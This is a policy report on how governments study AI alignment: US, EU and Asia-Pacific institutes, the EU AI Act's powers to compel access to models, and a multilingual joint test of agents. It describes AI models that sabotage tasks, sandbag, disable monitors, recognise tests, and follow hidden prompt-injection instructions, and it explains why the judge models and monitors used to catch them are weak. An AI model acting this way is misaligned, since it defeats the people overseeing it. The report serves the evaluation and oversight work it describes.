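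Other bodies may do it instead. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office, according to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). None of them comes from NIST or the Commerce Department. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Force is to implement the accord and that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If he does, the companies could end up defining alignment, monitoring it and writing the standard for their auditors.

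The Force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, was more demanding on 12 October, when he said that the government would not simply take the companies' word for the safety of their products, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify the results and enforce the law. Verification needs people who can test a frontier model. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, questioned whether the Force had enough expertise and noted that it did not include the federal cybersecurity agency. The Force could borrow staff from CAISI, which has some of the government's strongest technical people, including Christiano.

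### Is measurement the right job?

Supporters of the present arrangement can point to how much alignment research depends on sound measurement. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks ten times each, and always succeeds on 60 of them and always fails on the other 40. Its score is 60%. If an evaluator treats the 1,000 attempts as independent, the standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) is

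√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

But repeating the tasks has revealed nothing new. If the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, there are only 100 independent results, and the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points.

A three-point improvement in the next model might look meaningful under the first calculation but would mean very little under the second. Another 2026 NIST report, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use. This would help with UK AISI's sabotage tests, whose 297 scenarios are not independent either.

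Companies compete on test scores, so none of them is well placed to set the scoring rules. A standard also costs less than researching each new model, and anyone can use it. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, argued in 2025 that voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security, according to CIO Dive. Its members benefit from rules they can decline to follow, but the council also asked Congress to give CAISI adequate resources.

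This is a good argument for having a body that works on measurement, but a weaker one for having nothing else. Researchers can standardise a test once they agree on what it should detect, but they have not agreed on how to detect a model that hides its aims. Prompting failed in the auditing game, probes gave false alarms, and the newest Claude models can usually recognise UK AISI's simulations. A standards body that waits for a reliable method depends on others to invent it. At present, those others are the developers, a few non-profits and UK AISI, which may not always get access to the models in time.

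The United States has other ways to pay for this research. The National Science Foundation is a major federal funder of AI research and could support university work on the theory of alignment. But its grants would not by themselves give researchers access to unreleased models. CAISI already has agreements with developers under US jurisdiction, and no foreign government can order those developers to deny it access. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, since these are American companies, it would be good for the United States "to be able to do stuff that UK AISI does."

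The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make it harder for an administration to close the centre, but the extra money would mostly pay for more of the same work. A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would then license the organisations that audit frontier developers, and could in principle require auditors to test for sabotage or sandbagging. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

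## European bodies and the legal power to demand access

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order developers to provide access to their models for testing and fine those that refuse. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do this. The power comes from the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office enforces it. By early December the Office had demanded information from developers, but there was no public sign that it had ordered a test of any model.

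### A regulator with a safety unit

The European Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Of these, 38 worked in its AI safety unit and 34 in its regulation and compliance unit. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Office's other four units, which cover subjects such as robotics and health, mostly promote the use of AI.

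A research institute can choose a question because the answer would be useful and publish whatever it finds, but the AI Office has to establish whether a company is obeying the law. It must have a legal reason for each demand, let the company reply, and protect trade secrets. Its evidence may have to withstand a court challenge. UK AISI could usefully publish a result based on 17 transcripts of a sandbagging model, but the same result would be a weak basis for fining a company hundreds of millions of euros.

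No published alignment research by the Office can be found. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists tools and benchmarks for evaluating models among the Office's tasks, but describes them as measuring capabilities and reach. Much of the Office's other published work on safety concerns how companies should apply the rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for example, is a legal study of who inside a company should own, monitor and oversee risks. It also covers the duty to give those people enough money, information and computing power. A company's safety team could hardly look for sabotage without these resources.

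The Office has struggled to recruit. Its safety unit had no head until Matthieu Delescluse took the post in December 2025, a year and a half after the Office opened (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that recruitment took months, advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, and staff had to be EU citizens. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and at least two of the Office's employees moved there in 2025.

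Some of the gaps have since closed. The Brussels Times reported in July 2026, in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become lead scientific adviser, and that a panel of 60 independent experts had met for the first time. The Commission has also proposed adding 38 staff if the 2027 budget allows. Even if all 38 joined the safety and compliance units, the two units together would have 110 people, just over half the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has said they need.

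### From a request for documents to a fine

The European Commission calls informal technical meetings its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of answers for companies. It reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

The formal process usually begins under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm that only the most advanced models pose. A formal alert from the scientific panel is one likely reason for such an investigation.

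Under Article 92, the Commission may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission may ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a conversation. The Commission may also ask for any access that the company's own employees have. This would cover most of what white-box alignment research needs. The regulation does not mention fine-tuning, training data or checkpoints, but some employees work with all three, so the provision on employee access may cover them.

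The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the company can't train its next model to pass them.

The Commission can have its own staff do the testing or appoint independent experts, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission considers any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

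If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, it can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

The European Commission's *Article 101* covers fines, including for failing to give access. For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of T,

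maximum fine = the larger of 3% of T and €15 million.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while one with €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Before any fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

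Models already on sale before August 2025 do not come under the full powers until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The delay matters little for alignment research because that research is most urgent on the newest models.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

European rules address alignment mainly through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires developers to assess the danger of loss of control, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

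The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It gives misalignment, deception and evasion of human oversight as possible causes. It lists propensities that developers should consider, such as a model resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other AI systems. Evaluators are supposed to use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging. These topics include much of what UK AISI studies.

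Developers have to test their models, document the results and report serious incidents. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the main document, a Safety and Security Model Report, in which the developer explains how it assessed each risk and under what conditions it attacked its own model. If a developer finds that its programming agent disables a monitor in 3 of 1,000 simulated tasks, the report should describe the simulation and explain why the developer still considers the model safe enough to release. A regulator who knew the field would then ask whether the agent had recognised that it was in a simulation.

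The Code can't specify how developers should answer that question, because nobody has a reliable method. A developer could therefore run a weak test for sabotage, find nothing and still produce a complete report. The duty's usefulness depends on how well the Office's staff can judge the test.

Records of real use may reveal problems in a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The Office told signatories in July 2026 that a model's behaviour after release can feed into the assessment of its risks, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. "Marginal risk" clauses let a developer accept a danger because rival models already pose a similar one. The Office said that developers could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

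OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI have signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Commission has said it will apply stricter checks to companies that don't sign, according to Mondaq's *AI Act*.

### The first months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, and it sometimes got less access than UK AISI. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos Preview without getting access, while UK AISI was already testing the model. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

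The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on the 26th. Some went to developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name. The Office asked them how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice. Another set of requests, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

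Companies have a legal duty to answer. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. The questions about outside evaluators could help alignment researchers, because developers rarely publish the terms on which they give evaluators access. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, Arab48 reported, and the requests did not mean any company had broken the law.

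OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Office runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter especially for misalignment because a company's own researchers may be the only people who know that a model sabotaged an internal project.

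The Office is also working out which outside evaluators to trust with testing. At a workshop in July, it proposed scoring them on their qualifications and independence, and experts from 19 organisations commented. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says that evaluators should be free of a developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. Because the field is so small, this requirement will exclude some of the most experienced people.

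### France and the other member states

France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. INESIA coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and is not a separate legal entity. France is the only EU country with its own membership in the international network of AI institutes, to which the EU also belongs. INESIA focuses on evaluation and security, and has no known alignment programme comparable to Britain's.

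No alignment research team can be found at any other national government body in the EU. Some European alignment research, such as the work on evaluation awareness at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, relies on British public money through the Alignment Project.

### Whether compulsory access is enough

Compulsory access would help most with developers that don't cooperate. Almost all of UK AISI's published sabotage results concern Anthropic's models. The AI Office could demand access from every company that sells an advanced model in Europe, and the public could then compare the companies' models. The threat of a fine may also lead companies to offer more access voluntarily.

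But access to a model doesn't give officials a reliable way to audit it. The blue team in UK AISI's auditing game had the weights of all five models and 240 person-hours, but judged only two models correctly. European officials who obtained the same weights by legal order would face the same false alarms. Their safety unit has about 40 people, who also review documents and supervise companies, while UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. For now, UK AISI will probably learn more about misalignment from the models it is allowed to test than the Office will from its power to demand access.

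The law also suits investigations better than open-ended research. The Commission must give reasons for demanding access, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It could justify asking for a model's weights if it suspected that model of hiding its abilities, but a request for the weights of ten models under no suspicion, to compare how deception appears inside them, would be harder to justify.

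The Act will not give the Commission access to every model. A model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was, probably falls outside the Act because it is not on the European market. If the US government forbade a developer to show a model to foreigners, the developer might have to break American law, pay a European fine or leave the European market. The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate, since President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

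Campaigners still want the Office to act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise a public letter to the Commission's leaders, told Soares that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. She wants the Office to concentrate its few staff on the most capable models. She also doesn't want it to neglect loss of control merely because there has been no visible "warning shot", although the attack on Hugging Face was arguably one.

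In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to strengthen the draft rules. He welcomed access to weights because testing through an interface can miss sandbagging, and cited the evaluator METR's statement that its test of OpenAI's o3 was not robust to sandbagging. The final regulation adopted his proposal that experts declare their interests. He also asked for the length of an evaluation to match the model's complexity and risk, and for the Commission to be explicitly entitled to a version of the model without safeguards. The regulation includes neither provision, but it forbids constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, and the Commission could use this ban to have filters switched off.

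Developers have reason to worry about security as well as legal uncertainty. Giving more officials and experts access to a model's weights creates more opportunities for theft. In May, when reporters asked how the Commission would protect a model, its spokesman gave no specifics. The regulation now requires experts to maintain security protocols, and the Commission could reduce the risk further by testing on the developer's own computers with logging turned off. The risk of theft justifies limiting who handles the weights, but it is a weak reason to refuse tests that never move them.

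Uuk also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations, which the draft did not require. If the Office discovered a new form of sabotage in one company's model and kept it confidential, other developers would not know to look for it. The Office plans to discuss publication at a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether these evaluators should see internal models, training data and usage logs, and on what grounds a company could delay or censor their findings.

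## The Canadian, Japanese, Korean, Singaporean and Australian institutes and their joint tests

Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia also have AI safety institutes. None can order a developer to hand over a model, as the European Commission can, and none has tested as many unreleased models as UK AISI. They do much less alignment research than UK AISI, and most of the alignment research they fund takes place in universities. They also run joint tests with other governments, and have so far learned more from these tests about how to measure AI systems than about whether those systems are misaligned.

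### Canada pays for research

The Canadian institute opened in November 2024 inside the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). It has two research streams. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs one, with projects on subjects such as deepfakes, robots and autonomous agents. For the other, the research institute CIFAR received C$27 million to fund outside researchers.

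*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the CIFAR programme would start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that a much more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival, so alignment was not its first priority. In 2025 the programme spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Two larger projects were on fake evidence in courts and AI models' bias against some dialects, and the other ten received C$100,000 each. One of the ten, led by Yoshua Bengio, looks for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (CKPG Today, 2025). This work is close to alignment, because people can't easily supervise a model if they don't know why it acts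 as it does.

The institute first committed money explicitly to alignment in July 2025, when it promised C$1 million to the Alignment Project, the British-led grant fund. The money supports four Canadian projects, which each receive C$165,000 for one year and may be funded for a second, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The first year costs C$660,000, so the remaining C$340,000 would fund a second year for only two of the projects at the same rate.

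Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on failures so rare that ordinary tests will never show them. She plans to use statistical tools that other fields developed for rare events. One such tool is splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common stages. Suppose that once in a million tasks, an agent deletes a log to hide its own mistake. Researchers would need about three million ordinary tests to have a 95% chance of seeing this once. But perhaps the agent makes a mistake in one task out of 100, considers hiding it in one out of 100 of those cases, and deletes the log in one out of 100 of those. Researchers can save the runs that reach each stage and restart many copies from there. With 1,000 runs at each stage, they could estimate the overall rate from 3,000 runs:

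1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000.

The estimate would be rough, since each stage would produce only about ten successes. Splitting also fails if the agent reaches the bad action by a route the researchers haven't thought of. Still, the method could help with the problem UK AISI had in its sabotage tests, where finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios gave little information about rates below 1%.

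Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying what happens when a model resists correction. Suppose a company finds that its agent cheats on some tasks and retrains it on 200 examples of honest work. The agent may stop cheating on all tasks, or only on those that resemble the examples. Kong wants a statistical method for deciding whether developers can trust this kind of training as a safety measure or need something more fundamental.

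Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist there, is training models on simulated particle physics. Because he knows the exact rules behind the simulated data, he can check whether a model has learned those rules or only a pattern that resembles them. His project is the furthest from practical alignment, but developers face the same question when they want to know whether a model has learned to be honest or only to appear honest.

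According to CIFAR, a later group of eight projects returned to social questions, including Indigenous peoples' control of their data and how to certify AI for professional work. By then the programme had 24 projects, four of them explicitly about alignment.

The institute also advises ministers. In April 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The government had asked for a review after learning that OpenAI had banned a user without telling the police, and that user later carried out a mass shooting. The review concerns safeguards, specifically how a company deals with dangerous people.

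### Japan, Korea and Singapore

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on digital skills and security. Its best-known publications are two guides from September 2024. One lists what to check in an AI system, such as toxic output, false information, fairness, privacy and robustness. The other explains how to organise red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company that followed both guides would learn whether strangers could trick its chatbot into revealing customers' records, but it would learn less about whether an agent hides its mistakes from its owner.

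South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. Its founding remit covers possible loss of control over AI as well as misuse and technical faults. The remit gives the institute more explicit grounds for alignment research than the American mandate, but it doesn't show how much of that research the institute does. In the network's test of AI agents, the Korean researchers studied how a model's size and settings affect its safety.

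In May 2024, Singapore's government gave the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the additional role of national AI safety institute. The institute has a budget of about A$11 million a year, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian group that studies automated decision-making. Much of its published work is about testing, and it leads many of the international joint tests.

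Singapore's most direct contribution to alignment is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of researchers from universities, governments and AI companies, including Americans and Chinese. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they exist.

Alignment falls mainly under building. Researchers have to specify what a system should do, design one that does it, and verify that they have succeeded. For example, a hospital might tell an AI scheduler to treat as many patients as possible and find that it puts off everyone who needs a long appointment, because the specification was wrong. If the hospital corrects the instruction but the scheduler then learns to falsify its records, the fault lies in the training. The *Consensus* also includes research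 on the risk of losing control and on scalable oversight, so it covers much of the UK Alignment Team's agenda.

The document argues that competitors can share some of this research without giving up an advantage, as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The argument is strongest for testing and oversight methods and weaker for alignment techniques that also make a model more useful, because a company can sell that improvement. The document records agreement about what matters but does not commit any government to fund the research.

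### Australia's newer institute

The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025 as part of the industry department. The institute is to receive A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that, according to a budget document in Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. In 2026 it was still recruiting, and the minister responsible, Tim Ayres, said it would advise the government and not act as a regulator, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*.

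Australia's institute tests models, helps regulators respond to new risks and represents the country in international discussions. Its clearest link to alignment research is its support for the Alignment Project. It could also learn about alignment from the Australian government's agreement with Anthropic. iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government* reports that the company will share findings on new models' abilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations, and that it has similar agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

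The institute may soon become more influential because of an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into files connected to an old Medicare data portal. The government disclosed this in September and has since proposed a regulator for frontier AI, with the institute as its technical adviser. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a review of the incident also recommended that ministers consider making companies report misaligned behaviour within a fixed time. Such reports would give the institute evidence from real use, which laboratory tests can't provide. The government has not said when the rules would start or which models they would cover.

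### The network drops "safety" from its name

All five institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The other members are the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France and Kenya. In its mission statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, help people understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions.

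In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. It says the work is partly meant to build public trust, because people who trust AI are more likely to adopt it.

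The new name implies a narrower aim than the old one. A measurement network can limit itself to accurately measuring how often a model lies, while a safety network might also be expected to look for ways to stop it. The change probably made little difference to alignment research, because the members' main joint projects had been tests and a research agenda on AI-generated images, video and text. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names that year. The narrower aim may also help ten governments stay in the network, since they can agree on how to calculate an error rate without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

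### Testing agents in nine languages

The network has run three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was a small trial by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which compared how models behave in different languages. The third examined agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, and the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

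*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this third test in detail. Researchers from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the other, on hacking. The hacking half used the American institute's version of one set of puzzles, although that institute did not take part.

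For the first half, the researchers adapted tasks from public tests, and Kenya wrote some new ones. There were three kinds of task:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake identity. The agent should refuse.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent should do the task and ignore the instruction.
- A user asks for something harmless that could go wrong. For example, one of the posts the user wants to publish contains a password. The agent should leave it out or ask.

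The institutes translated these tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, with 156 tasks in each language. They also had to translate the agents' simulated tools, which was harder. If a person's name changed in the task but not in the tool's address book, the agent would fail because of the translation.

Singapore ran every task on two models. Two other models judged the results, and people who knew the language then judged them separately. The report does not name the models:

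| Model | Role | Type | Result across the nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent | Larger, closed | Passed 33% to 57% of tasks, 46% on average |
| B | Agent | Smaller, open-weight | Passed 14% to 35% of tasks, 23% on average |
| C | Judge | Large, closed | Disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks |
| D | Judge | Smaller, open-weight | Disagreed with people on 23% to 41% of tasks |

These pass rates are low. The best results in the previous test, which used ordinary conversation, reached about 99%, but the two tests are not directly comparable because they used different models and subjects. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of Model A's results. No language was consistently safer than the others.

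### What the pass rates hide

An agent could fail this test by being dangerous or by being incompetent. For example, it failed if a user asked it to send a harmless email and it couldn't operate the email tool. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for harmful and harmless tasks, because very different agents can have the same combined rate. Suppose two agents each receive 50 tasks of each kind. The first refuses every harmful task but fails every harmless one because it can't use its tools. The second completes all 100 tasks. Both have a pass rate of 50%, although only the second would help a criminal.

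Some passes were also misleading. When an agent read a social media profile with a hidden instruction, it sometimes copied the instruction as if it were ordinary text. The agent passed because it did nothing harmful, but it hadn't recognised the attack. An attacker who presented the instruction more convincingly might have succeeded.

The samples are also small. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a five-point gap between two languages could easily be chance. Each model did each task only once per language, so the researchers couldn't tell a consistent weakness from bad luck.

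The most important result for alignment research is that the judging models disagreed with people. The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure because the agent had already started, but a judge might pass it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge wrote that an agent had begun a harmful task but still classified its response as an outright refusal.

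For example, suppose people pass 50 out of 100 runs, and a judge wrongly passes 20 of the other 50 and wrongly fails 5 of the good ones. The judge disagrees with people on 25% of the runs, which is within the range for both judges, but its pass rate is 65% instead of 50%. Newer graders may be much better, but similar leniency would weaken UK AISI's sabotage tests, because people check only the transcripts that a model flags.

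Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so testing in local languages matters for alignment. If a company uses one model to monitor another, and the monitor handles Telugu poorly, oversight will be weakest for Telugu speakers. Discovering this weakness requires testing in Telugu, which an institute can do if its staff read the language.

A few agents also identified their test environment as artificial. While creating a false identity and using it to apply for a US Social Security number, one wrote that people should use such simulations responsibly. In the English-language tests, the researchers found at least two such cases with Model A and five with Model B. Many of these cases resulted from badly designed tools, so more realistic tools should help. UK AISI found that a more realistic setting helped in its sabotage tests.

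The French and Korean institutes ran their own variations. France simplified the judges' instructions, which had asked them to identify the type of task even though the researchers already knew it. Korea changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger versions of a model were generally safer than smaller ones, with one exception on fraud that it couldn't explain.

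### Repeating the hacking puzzles

In the other half of the test, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles from two collections. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The teams changed one condition at a time, such as the prompt, the tools, the temperature or the limit on how much text a model could process.

Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of puzzles mattered far more than anything else, so comparing two models' scores from different tests can be misleading. The success rate fell at higher temperatures for only one of the two models.

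A tester could easily mistake failures at the text limit for evidence that a model needed more room. On the harder puzzles, one model reached the limit in 81% of its failed attempts. But when the researchers doubled the limit, it solved hardly any more puzzles, because it had been spending the extra text on approaches that weren't working.

Repetition turned out to be important. On the easier collection, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others, so a single attempt would have given an unreliable picture of what it could do. If a model succeeds with probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

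1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The second figure is more useful if an attacker can keep trying. The same formula applies to misbehaviour. An agent that leaks a password in 2% of tasks has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tasks.

Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each puzzle and then levelled off, so testers with little money would do better to add new puzzles than to run the old ones ten times each.

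Little of this joint test concerned alignment. The harmful requests tested the models' safeguards, the hidden instructions tested their resistance to attackers, and the puzzles tested their ability to hack. The tasks in which nobody intended harm came closest to testing alignment, because the agent had to keep to limits its owner would want but hadn't stated. But an agent that publishes a password has probably been careless, and none of the tasks was designed to test whether an agent would pursue its own aims or conceal what it had done.

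### Small budgets and borrowed access

These institutes differ from UK AISI partly because they have less money. The Canadian, Singaporean and Australian institutes each have roughly A$7 million to A$11 million a year. The ADM+S Centre puts UK AISI's allocation in the 2025 spending review at about A$460 million, more than 15 times Australia's four-year budget, although the two sums may not cover the same number of years. A small institute that also has to advise ministers, work with regulators and test for fraud will have few people left to study sabotage.

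Access to models is the other constraint. Canada got access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 through its cyber security centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). In Australia, access went to security agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure. Japan and South Korea were reportedly also on the access list, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Access was meant for finding weaknesses in the countries' software, not for studying the model. By then, UK AISI had published its finding that Mythos Preview sometimes continued sabotage that another model had begun.

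It therefore makes sense for the smaller institutes to test open-weight models, share methods and give grants. They also have their own advantages. A Korean researcher can judge a model's Korean better than a British researcher can, and Singapore supplied some of the questions for Google's double-blind trial.

But lack of money and access can't fully explain why they do so little alignment research. UK AISI's auditing game needed only small teams and open models, so any of these five institutes could afford to repeat it. They have chosen to focus more on fraud, deepfakes and language, which affect their citizens now. That choice is reasonable for each country, but if every small institute makes it, governments will depend almost entirely on Britain for research on misalignment.

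Paying into a British fund is a sensible way around this, because it lets a small country support alignment research without building a team that can choose between proposals. But it leaves contributors dependent on British decisions. UK AISI did not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, so Canada and Australia may have to find another way to distribute any new money.

### The British offer of November 2026

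On 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise of our AI Security Institute to other countries". No government appears to have publicly accepted the offer in the first days after the announcement, and it is too early to expect results.

Some sharing had already begun. In May the British and Australian institutes agreed to exchange research findings, information about new models' abilities and possibly staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October Britain and Canada promised to discuss evaluation methods regularly and said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

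Staff exchanges could substantially help alignment research. A researcher who has spent six months running a sabotage test will know which results to distrust, which is hard to learn from a published paper. After an exchange, a small institute could run the test on open models in its own language.

The offer can't give other countries the access to unreleased models that they most lack, because UK AISI's own access depends on the developers and, as the events of September suggested, on the American government. Britain may also not be free to share everything it learns. Its agreement with Canada sends sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are outside that alliance, so they may receive Britain's methods without its most sensitive findings.
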